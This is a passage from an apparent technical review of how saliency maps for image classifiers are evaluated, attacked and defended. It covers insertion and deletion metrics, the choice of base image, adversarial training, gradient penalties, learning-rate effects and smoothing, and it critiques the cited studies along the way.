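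Nieradzik and colleagues tested 14 saliency methods and the two control maps on five networks and three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays), for 15 combinations of network and dataset. The new metric ranked the edge detector second to last and the random map last, as it should, in all 15. Blurred insertion ranked each control correctly in 12. Insertion with a black base image ranked the edge detector correctly in 4 and the random map in 11, while deletion ranked the edge detector correctly in 3 and the random map in 2. Confidence rose or stayed level in 97 per cent of steps.

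The new metric also ranked the methods slightly more consistently across the 15 combinations. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between two combinations was 0.47, against 0.43 for blurred insertion and 0.24 for deletion. The gap between 0.47 and 0.43 is small compared with the standard deviation of the individual correlations, which was 0.25 for the new metric and 0.31 for blurred insertion.

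The table gives average scores for some of the methods. Recipro-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are both relatives of Grad-CAM.

| Map | Undoing a perturbation | Insertion, blurred | Insertion, black | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.295 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.371 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.772 | 0.679 | 0.321 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.273 |
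| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.401 | 0.332 |
| Random | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best current method. The plain gradient comes second here, though it comes last among the 14 methods on blurred insertion.

There is a simple reason to be suspicious of that result. To first order, the perturbation raises the loss by

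$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \frac{1}{255}\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so undoing it at value $i$ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $|\partial L/\partial x_i|$. The ranking that lowers the loss fastest is then the size of the loss gradient, which is a plain gradient map in all but name. The metric builds its perturbation from the gradient and then rewards maps that resemble the gradient, much as insertion favours RISE. The high share of rising steps is partly built in as well, because every step removes a change that the program chose in order to do harm. The approximation can't be exact for a perturbation strong enough to change the class, which leaves room for SmoothGrad to come out ahead of the plain gradient.

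The control maps are still informative, because a metric that scores random numbers above Grad-CAM is flawed, and deletion did this on the overall averages. But passing this test shows only that a metric can distinguish saliency maps from noise, not which of two real methods is better. The new metric also seems to measure sensitivity to tiny changes more than each pixel's contribution to the decision.

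#### A confusion of names

This procedure uses an adversarial perturbation to evaluate the saliency map, not to attack it, and the map comes from the original image. The same is true of the robustness analysis of Hsieh and colleagues, which uses adversarial perturbations of the input to judge a ranking. A high score from either procedure doesn't show that a map would survive an attack, and neither score is an adversarial insertion score in the sense used here.

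A study could combine the two ideas by attacking the map with one perturbation and then using the attacked ranking to undo a different one. It would need separate names for the two perturbations. It would also have a problem with adversarially trained networks, because changing each value by one step would rarely alter their predictions. Step 2 would then discard most of the images and keep only those on which the network is weakest.

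#### What this does to the drop

Both scores in an attack experiment use partly restored images, and the problem this causes cancels out if the two rankings produce similar-looking images. But the original map might highlight one compact region while the attacked map highlights thousands of scattered dots. Early in the test, the classifier would then receive a recognisable fragment of a dog from the first ranking and something like static from the second. Some of the drop in score would come from the scatter, even if the dots covered the same dog.

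A random ranking scatters pixels evenly, so it isn't a fair control for a map that forms blobs. The map of a different photograph, made with the same method, can be a better control because it has the same texture but no specific information about the image under test. If the attacked map scores no better than this control, the loss is more likely to be real.

Another approach, ROAR, removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retrains the classifier, so that images with missing pixels are no longer unlike its training data. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* omits ROAR because of the computation it requires. A further objection for explanation attacks is that the retrained network isn't the one whose map the attacker changed.

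### The base image favours some methods over others

A linear classifier shows how the base image influences the score. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + a$, where $a$ is a constant, and let $b$ be the base image. If $T$ is the set of pixels restored so far, the output is

$$f(b) + \sum_{i \in T} w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

In a linear model with weights $w$, restoring pixel $i$ from its baseline value $b_i$ to its original value $x_i$ adds $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ to the output. The area under the insertion curve is therefore largest when pixels are restored in descending order of this quantity. This order depends on $b$, so which saliency method scores highest also depends on $b$.

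For a linear model with a base image of zeros, the best ranking is by $w_i x_i$. Picard and colleagues prove that input times gradient, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (covering one pixel at a time) all produce this ranking, so they are optimal. The plain gradient ranks by $w_i$ alone, which generally isn't optimal.

They also consider a base in which each missing pixel keeps its value and gains random noise between 0 and 1, and conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal. But the printed argument reverses the order. Such noise raises a pixel by 0.5 on average, so restoring it adds $-w_i/2$ on average, and the pixels with the *lowest* weights should come first. Their ranking would be correct for noise that darkens the pixels. In either case, the best ranking no longer depends on the pixel values, so their main point still holds that two reasonable bases can make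 different saliency methods optimal, even for the simplest possible model.

For a linear model, integrated gradients with baseline $\bar{x}$ gives pixel $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. If the baseline is also the base image, these scores rank the pixels in the best possible order, whatever that image looks like. Computing integrated gradients from a black baseline and then testing them on a black base image therefore gives them an advantage.

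#### The same attack can lower the score or raise it

Suppose a linear classifier uses only two pixels, a bright one with value 0.9 and weight 1, and a dark one with value 0.1 and weight −2. Because the dark pixel's weight is negative, its darkness is evidence for the class. An attack moves the dark pixel from second to first in the saliency ranking. The table shows how much each pixel adds to the logit when restored, and how much the attack reduces the area under the logit curve.

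| Base image | Bright pixel adds | Dark pixel adds | Drop after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| White (1) | −0.1 | 1.8 | −0.95 |

The same attack appears to damage the saliency map when the insertion test starts from a black image, and to improve it when the test starts from a grey or white one. A black image can't show that a dark pixel is missing, so the test treats dark pixels as if they had already been inserted.

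This reversal comes entirely from the tester's choice of base image, not from the attacker's perturbation. Both scores must therefore use the same base image. For a blurred base, this means blurring the original photograph both times, because blurring the attacked image would produce a slightly different base. For the same reason, a drop on only one base image is weak evidence.

#### How much the base matters in real networks

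Picard and colleagues tested 11 base images on a ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs. Some replaced pixels with a constant value, such as zero, a random colour or the dataset's average colour. Others used noise, shuffled the pixels, or scrambled the image's frequency components. Under deletion, the ranking of the saliency methods changed so much between bases that the same method could look excellent or mediocre. Researchers might therefore be tempted to pick the base that suits them.

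The insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50, though less so on a vision transformer. Picard and colleagues think the rankings agree because all the insertion tests share a flaw. Each test starts from an unnatural image and, on their account, favors the methods that make it resemble the network's training data in the fewest steps, whatever the base. When they compared 12 methods on 10 bases, rankings by insertion score minus deletion score also varied with the base.

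They also fed plain base images to a ResNet50V2 and found that it classified some of them with high confidence. A network can therefore detect evidence for a class in an image that looks empty to a person. When this happens, the early part of the insertion curve reflects how quickly the restored pixels overcome that evidence, as well as how informative they are.

In their view, a good base image should remove information about the class but still be an ordinary input for the network. None of the existing base images did both. They also give a good argument against using a generative model to paint in plausible content. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the snow is removed, the generative model will fill the missing background around the dog with more snow. The classifier can then use the snow as evidence again, so the snow appears not to matter in the test.

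They make a separate base image for each network. They fix the amplitude of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust the phases until the activations just before the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The network's output then comes almost entirely from the last layer's biases. In their tests, this gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. However, they measured information removal by how low the logits were, and setting the activations to zero almost guarantees a good result on that measure.

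A base image that depends on the network is a sensible choice for testing one attack on one network, because both insertion scores use the same base. It's less suitable for comparing a defended network with an undefended one, because each would get a different base, which could account for part of any difference between their drops in score. Reporting the drop on at least two ordinary bases, such as black and blurred images, takes less computation and is easier to interpret. If the sign or order of the results changes between these bases, the experiment hasn't shown which map is more robust.

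### Other tests of faithfulness can disagree

Another test of faithfulness can contradict the insertion score even when a study uses one network, sensible controls and several base images.

The insertion and deletion scores can disagree about which saliency method is best. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, nine methods were tested on an ordinary ResNet-50. SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of pixels, had the best deletion score (0.077) but the third-worst insertion score (0.631). RISE had the best insertion score but an unremarkable deletion score (0.108). The methods were all tested on the same network, so differences in network confidence can't explain the disagreement.

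Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation for this. They describe every test of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published tests in this form and sort them into three groups. The first group tests whether the saliency values predict changes in the output, and the second tests whether the output depends on the highlighted features. Insertion belongs to the third group, which tests whether the highlighted features are enough to support the output, or whether the remaining features can change without affecting it.

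| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Claim about the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Predicted and observed changes agree | The values predict what a change will do |
| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted features removed | Output falls | The decision depends on these features |
| Insertion | Only the top-ranked features restored, at many sizes | Output is high | These features are enough |

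They consider three explanations for the conflict. People might have different ideas of what faithfulness is. The tests might be imperfect measurements of one quantity, like two thermometers that differ by a degree. Or the meaning of "faithful" might be incomplete, and each test completes it differently. They argue for the third explanation, because a saliency map doesn't come with instructions for interpreting it. One can read the same heatmap to mean that the bright pixels are sufficient for the decision or that the decision depends on them, and only one of these may be true.

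The argument is convincing for the tests it covers, but its framework makes the case easier to make. The framework admits only tests that judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so the tests were bound to share a standard, and a test that examined the network's internal computation couldn't appear in the comparison. The argument also leaves open whether the base image is part of the claim or just a source of measurement error, which is awkward because so much depends on it.

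Their main case study covers notices that tell people why a bank refused them credit, and one example shows the conflict. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but either alone adds nothing. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. All four apply to this applicant, so the total is 9.5.

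Consider two rankings of these factors:

- **Ranking 1:** missed payments, inquiries, short history, high use.
- **Ranking 2:** short history, missed payments, inquiries, high use.

Restoring factors in the first order gives risk scores of 0, 3, 5.5, 5.5 and 9.5, and restoring them in the second gives 0, 0, 3, 5.5 and 9.5. The areas under these curves are 4.69 and 3.31, so the first ranking does better on insertion, where higher is better. Removing factors in the first order gives 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0 and 0, and removing them in the second gives 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0 and 0. These areas are 3.81 and 3.19, so the second ranking does better on deletion, where lower is better. The two metrics disagree because a short history adds nothing on its own, but removing it cancels the whole joint effect.

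Suppose an attack changes the first ranking into the second. The insertion score falls by 1.38 and the deletion score improves by 0.63. The attack has made the explanation worse for someone who wants a set of reasons that quickly add up to a refusal. But an applicant looking for the one thing to correct is better off with the attacked ranking, because correcting the credit history lowers the risk score by 4, and no other correction lowers it by more. Correcting high use would lower it by the same amount, but both rankings put high use last.

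Images can contain the same kind of interaction. A classifier might need both an ear and a muzzle to recognise a dog. An attack that raises only the ear in the saliency ranking would then worsen the insertion score but leave the deletion score unchanged or even improve it. So a drop in the insertion score doesn't mean the map has become less faithful in every sense.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose. For a study of explanation attacks, this means deciding beforehand what users will infer from the map. The doctor in the biopsy example wants to know which tissue the diagnosis depends on. Deletion tests this more directly than insertion does, so a study for that use should also report deletion scores before and after the attack, with the same base image and controls.

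## Can training make saliency maps hold up under attack?

Training can make a saliency map change much less under attack, sometimes without reducing accuracy. But a map that changes less does not necessarily rank the important pixels highest, which is what insertion tests. Of the studies compared here, only the one by Joo and colleagues measured insertion under attack. The others mostly measured how much the map changed, and several used random noise to change it.

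### What adversarial training adds to the loss

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training image with the loss on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct class. To first order, the worst perturbation moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so the quantity in brackets is roughly

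$$L(x, y) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values. The second term pushes the network towards small input gradients near the training images, and two small gradients can't be far apart. But nothing in the loss refers to the saliency map, and two tiny gradients can still point in completely different directions.

The same term helps explain why adversarially trained networks tend to have sparse maps, with most of the importance on a few pixels. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have the same L2 length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41, so the penalty is smaller for the sparse one.

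Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two classes and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They analyse a close variant of adversarial training, which adds to the ordinary loss the largest harmful change in the output within the budget, along with a penalty on large weights. They let the training set and the network grow while both penalties shrink at matched rates. In the limit, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable risk and, among all such classifiers, one that minimises

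$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. For a linear classifier the expression becomes $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, a well-known recipe for sparse weights. So adversarial training acts as a tie-breaker between equally good classifiers, and the tie goes to the one with sparser gradients.

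The proof doesn't cover deep networks or the standard form of adversarial training, but experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fit the prediction. Even adversarial training with a small perturbation budget, which left accuracy about the same, made the gradients smaller and sparser. One sparsity measure counts the gradient values below a fixed threshold, so it would also rise if every value shrank. But Lunk and colleagues found the same trend with Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. Neither adversarial training with an L2 budget nor weight decay raised Hoyer sparsity, as one would expect if the L1 penalty causes the sparsity.

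A sparse map isn't necessarily a stable one. In the earlier example, the maps on either side of the kink, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, are both as sparse as possible, yet they highlight different inputs. Lunk and colleagues measured neither stability nor insertion, so their result explains what the maps look like but not how well they resist an attack.

### Penalties aimed at the map

Other methods penalize the gradient, or changes in it, directly in the loss. A gradient penalty adds $\lambda\|\nabla_x \log p_y(x)\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. A curvature penalty adds an estimate of the size of the input Hessian, which limits how fast the gradient can change.

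*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) targets integrated gradients. For each training image, the method searches within the budget for a nearby image $x'$ that changes the attribution as much as possible, and adds

$$\lambda \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \|\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\|_1$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ is the vector of integrated gradients of the loss along the line from $x$ to $x'$. By completeness, its entries add up to $L(x') - L(x)$, the rise in the loss that adversarial training is meant to limit. Suppose two pixels have entries of 0.5 and −0.4. The loss has risen by only 0.1, so adversarial training has little to correct, but the absolute values add up to 0.9. The penalty therefore also limits large changes in attribution that cancel out in the loss. The IG-SUM-NORM variant adds the same kind of term to the adversarial loss.

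*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proposes a penalty on the angle between two maps, $1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x})\big)$. To save time, the method takes $\tilde{x}$ from the prediction attack that adversarial training has already run. This shortcut is questionable because a prediction attack may produce images whose maps have barely changed. Ghorbani and colleagues measured a right angle between the direction that most damages the prediction and the direction that most damages the map.

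*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) trains a classifier so that the gradient of the correct class resembles the image. Two nearly identical images would then have similar gradients, since each gradient resembles its own image. The loss uses the cosine distance between gradient and image, and also pushes another class's gradient away from the image. A drawback is that this training favors maps that look like the photograph, so they look convincing whether or not the classifier depends on everything they show.

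Kamath and colleagues point out that studies of these penalties have usually judged robustness by top-k intersection and rank correlation. An exception is Joo and colleagues, who included the image-alignment method, which they call IGA, in their adversarial insertion experiments on the small LeNet.

Training time is the main practical obstacle. Joo and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IGA took 26 times as long as ordinary training and the curvature penalty took 9 times as long. On ImageNet100, the curvature penalty took 14 times as long. Their own method took 4.1 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 times as long on ImageNet100.

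### Why Joo and colleagues need two terms

Earlier penalties tried to keep the L2 distance between nearby gradients small:

$$\Gamma_{\ell_2} = \|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2$$

Joo and colleagues object that a network can reduce this distance without stabilising its map. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 0.1 makes every logit and its gradient a tenth as large. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ become $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, and the distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.14. The predicted class doesn't change, and neither do the maps a viewer sees, because they are rescaled for display. In practice, the ordinary classification loss discourages this shrinking because smaller logits lower confidence, but the penalty still encourages it.

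They therefore add a cosine term, which ignores the length of the gradients:

$$\Gamma_{\cos} = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla f(x+\delta),\, \nabla f(x)\big)\Big)$$

In the example it is 0.5 both before and after the shrinking. They also prove that for a small step of length $\varepsilon$,

$$\Gamma_{\cos} \le \frac{\varepsilon\,\|H\|_F + O(\varepsilon^2)}{\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

The bound depends on the Hessian *divided by* the length of the gradient, so a curvature penalty that shrinks both in proportion achieves nothing.

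The cosine term isn't enough on its own either, because it leaves the length of the gradient free to vary. The gradient could keep its direction throughout the training neighbourhood but shrink almost to nothing at the edge, and just beyond the edge it could reverse. Joo and colleagues expect this to make training unstable, and too strong a cosine term did produce the "broken" maps described earlier. The L2 term discourages such changes in length. The full loss is

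$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y) + \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\lambda_{\cos}\Gamma_{\cos} + \lambda_{\ell_2}\Gamma_{\ell_2}\big]$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The program draws $\delta$ at random, once per image and training step. This avoids the costly search for the worst perturbation, but it also means that training never directly targets the attacker's choice. The method also works on ReLU networks, where a penalty on the logit's Hessian would be zero almost everywhere. It compares gradients at two separate points, and those gradients still depend on the weights.

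The networks trained with both terms had the highest adversarial insertion scores for the plain gradient. They lost at most one point of accuracy, partly because Joo and colleagues considered only settings within that limit.

### A larger learning rate as a defence

Mehrpanah and colleagues claim that ordinary training with a larger learning rate gives much of the same protection. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 networks from scratch on Imagenette and attacked the log-probability maps. They measured sensitivity by the score of the attack described earlier, which is 0 for identical maps and at most 2.

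| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
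| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

(Sharpness-aware minimisation trains against the worst small change to the weights. For the transformer, the last row uses different learning rates for different parts of the network.)

On the ResNet-50, the larger learning rate reduces sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 (from an angle of about 35 degrees to about 6). Accuracy also rises by six points. The gradient penalty does about as well but takes roughly four times as long to train.

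#### How the learning rate reaches the map

A larger learning rate first limits curvature with respect to the weights. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$, where $h$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200, while 0.1 allows only 20.

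A link between weights and pixels then carries this over to the input. If $W$ is the matrix of first-layer weights, then

$$W(x + \delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Big)\, x$$

so a change of $\delta$ in the image has the same effect as a certain small change in the weights. A network that responds smoothly to small changes in its weights should therefore also respond smoothly to small changes in the image, unless its weights are very large compared with its inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a larger learning rate doesn't increase the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. One condition is that a ratio of activations to weights, added up over the layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

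Joo and colleagues' objection to curvature penalties applies here too. The theorem limits the Hessian, but the angle between two maps depends on the Hessian relative to the gradient. The evidence for more stable maps therefore has to come from the experiments, which do compare rescaled maps.

#### How much the table supports

The ResNet-50 with smooth activations swapped in after training has the lowest sensitivity, 0.00, but its accuracy is 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. A classifier that no longer responds to the image can have a perfectly stable map. Accuracy is probably this low because the new activation feeds later layers values that never occurred in training. For example, softplus turns an input of 0 into $\ln 2/\beta$ instead of 0. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this case to argue that studies should always report accuracy alongside robustness.

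They add up each method's ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, amount of computation and number of settings to tune, and the larger learning rate comes first. On accuracy and sensitivity alone, the gradient penalty is slightly ahead, with a total of 7 against 8 (lower is better). The argument for the larger learning rate is that it does almost as well with much less computation.

The ordinary network may also be a weak baseline. If changing only the learning rate raises accuracy by six points, the original rate was probably too small, and the improvement in the map partly reflects better tuning. This casts doubt on any study that compares a carefully tuned defence with an untuned network. The ten-step attack may also have missed larger changes in the maps. The comparison doesn't use insertion, so it can't show whether the steadier maps rank pixels well.

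### Why attention maps don't gain in the same way

A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and each attention layer computes weights for how much each patch draws on every other. An attention map displays these weights rather than a gradient, so lower input curvature doesn't directly stabilise it.

Softmax makes each patch's attention weights positive and scales them to add up to one. How far an attack can move these weights depends on how concentrated they can become. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this concentration by entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$, which is highest when attention is evenly spread and zero when it all falls on one patch.

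If a layer attending to four patches can put all its attention on one, an attack might move it all to another, which changes the attention weights by an L2 distance of 1.41. If the layer can favour one patch only slightly, with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, moving the peak to another patch changes them by 0.28. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, in general, the largest possible change shrinks as the lowest attainable entropy of the attention weights rises.

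A larger learning rate tends to increase the weights that produce the attention scores, which allows attention to become more concentrated. An earlier theoretical result gives a lower limit on attention entropy that falls exponentially as those weights grow. A larger learning rate, which steadies gradient maps, can therefore leave attention maps easier to change.

The theorem covers every attention pattern that the entropy limit allows, whether or not a small change to the image could produce it. It therefore describes the range of patterns open to an attacker in principle, not how much damage an attack will do. Experiments on Imagenette partly fill this gap by showing that layers whose attention was further from uniform were also more sensitive to the attack.

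To test whether normalisation was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a version whose attention weights need not add up to one. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, a larger learning rate then did make the attention maps more robust. Other activation functions worked less well, and the modified network can't reuse the weights of an existing transformer. They present the change as a check on the theory rather than a finished defence.

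### Steadier maps or steadier outputs?

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve stability by one measure while worsening it by another. They compared three networks on each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One had ordinary training and one had adversarial training. The third had adversarial training plus a block that smooths the network's internal feature maps:

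$$A \;\rightarrow\; A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

$G_\sigma$ blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, and the convolution mixes the blurred maps. This is meant to damp the small, rapid variations in the features that would otherwise make the input gradient erratic. But the block adds the blurred version to the original $A$, so those variations can still pass through. The amount of smoothing in practice therefore has to be measured.

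Input-side stability is the structural similarity between the maps of a clean image and a copy with Gaussian noise, when the noise doesn't change the prediction. Ordinary training did worst on all three datasets, adversarial training did better, and adding the smoothing block helped further, most clearly on Imagenette. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, and lower scores are better. The table gives each result for ordinary training, then adversarial training, then adversarial training with smoothing.

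| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Output-side score, plain gradient | Output-side score, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training makes the output-side score worse in all six comparisons, and smoothing recovers only 5 to 79 per cent of what was lost. Bhusal and colleagues' claim that smoothing restores stability is too strong for these figures. However, a second table in the paper gives 4.16 for integrated gradients on the smoothed CIFAR-10 network, which would be better than ordinary training.

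The worse score after adversarial training doesn't necessarily mean that the maps became less stable. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 0.2 and its logits by 0.1, for a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 0.15 and 0.05, both the map and the output are steadier, but the ratio rises to 3. Adversarial training is meant to steady the output, so the measure partly penalises it for succeeding. Reporting the two changes separately would show whether the maps became less stable.

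Adversarial training with smoothing lowered accuracy on Imagenette by almost 30 points, and the resulting network classified only 13.5 per cent of images correctly under a prediction attack. That is barely better than guessing among ten classes, so these results can't show much about what successful adversarial training does to a saliency map.

#### What 65 people preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated maps of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced them. The average ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively.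 In a direct comparison, 58 per cent chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand, 27 per cent chose the adversarially trained network's and 15 per cent chose the ordinary network's.

The students clearly preferred the maps from adversarially trained networks, although smoothing added only 0.06 points of trust. But the study included no attacked maps and didn't test whether the students' trust was justified. An attacker would want to produce a clear, convincing map, so higher trust helps only if the map is also harder to manipulate.

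Their stability tests used noise rather than an explanation attack, and they checked faithfulness by removing pixels from unattacked images. Neither test gives an adversarial insertion score.

### Does the advantage survive on larger datasets?

Kamath and colleagues report that adversarial training makes saliency maps more robust on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. On Flower, both adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM made integrated gradients more robust to the top-k attack. On ImageNet, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The table shows the average overlap between the original and perturbed maps, with the ordinary network first. LENS recall, which tolerates small shifts, uses a 7 × 7 window here.

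| Saliency map | Top-k intersection | LENS recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.72 |
| Input times gradient | 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.97 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training makes the three gradient-based maps clearly less stable by top-k intersection, but it makes LRP and DeepLIFT much more stable. Most of the gradient-based maps' loss goes away when stability is measured with LENS. These figures come from tests with random-sign noise, so they don't show how the maps would hold up against an attack.

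Sparsity may explain part of the pattern. If only a few hundred pixels in a map have substantial scores, the rest of the top 1,000 have nearly equal scores close to zero. A little noise can reshuffle these pixels without visibly changing the map. Weighting each pixel by its score is one way to check this explanation.

Training may still be able to protect maps of large photographs. Joo and colleagues found gains under a real attack on ImageNet100, though they were smaller than those on CIFAR-10. Using insertion scores on ImageNet to evaluate adversarial training itself would require the controls for confidence discussed earlier.

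### Training on the insertion score itself

If the insertion score is what matters, one could train the network to raise it. *Explanation-Based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-Aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023) introduces ID-ExpO, which fine-tunes a classifier with extra loss terms that reward high insertion scores and low deletion scores. The ordinary metrics can't serve directly as a loss because they depend on a ranking, which isn't differentiable, so ID-ExpO uses differentiable versions of both. The same problem stops an attacker from directly maximising the loss of top-k pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata report more faithful explanations by these metrics, with accuracy still high.

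The network may learn to score well on the insertion test without its maps becoming more informative. In the four-patch example, the original ranking scored 0.6875. Suppose training on insertion alone made the network 85 per cent confident whenever some but not all of the patches were visible, and left its confidence on the base and full images unchanged. Every possible ranking, including a random one, would then score 0.7625. An attack couldn't lower that score, so the map would appear both better and perfectly robust even though its ranking would be uninformative.

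Including deletion in the loss prevents this particular shortcut. If both tests used the same base image, the deletion score would also be 0.7625, so the difference between the two scores would fall from 0.37 to zero.

But the combined loss can also reward a network for using less of the evidence in an image. Imagine a network that relies entirely on patch A and is 90 per cent confident when A is visible and 10 per cent confident otherwise. Its insertion score is 0.80 and its deletion score 0.20, a difference of 0.60. The map is accurate, since A is the only patch that affects the network's confidence. The network has become easier to explain because it ignores useful evidence in the other patches, but it would fail on a photograph in which something covers A.

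An attack can also lower such a network's insertion score by more. Reversing the ranking now reduces the score from 0.80 to 0.20, a drop of 0.60, compared with 0.37 before. ID-ExpO's extra terms use the map of the unattacked image, so they reward a high non-adversarial score but don't directly penalize changes in the ranking when the image is perturbed.

ID-ExpO optimises a version of the insertion score, while adversarial training tends to lower that score by reducing the network's confidence. ID-ExpO is therefore likely to score higher than an adversarially trained network even if its maps are no more useful. A fairer test would attack both networks' maps, compare each score with that of a random ranking on the same network, and use a base image not used in training.

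## Can smoothing or a proof protect a saliency map?

Smoothing can make a saliency map harder to manipulate without retraining the network. Some smoothed maps also have a provable limit on how much any small perturbation can change them. The proofs only cover perturbations much smaller than those in most published attacks, and they don't limit how much the map's insertion score can drop.

### How smoothing lowers the curvature

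SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of the image. Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which takes less computation because it computes the map only once, on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. The original network still makes the prediction. An attacker uses softplus with a large $\beta$ to imitate the original network closely, while a defender wants a small $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues find that a value around 1 works well.

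Averaging signed gradients over noise $\eta$ gives the gradient of an averaged classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\eta)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

The smoothed model's Hessian at each input is the average of the original model's Hessians nearby, so positive and negative curvature cancel. In the earlier two-pixel illustration, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, about half the width of a ripple, cuts the first pixel's largest derivative from 10 to about 0.11. The second pixel's derivative is always 1, so it now ranks first everywhere.

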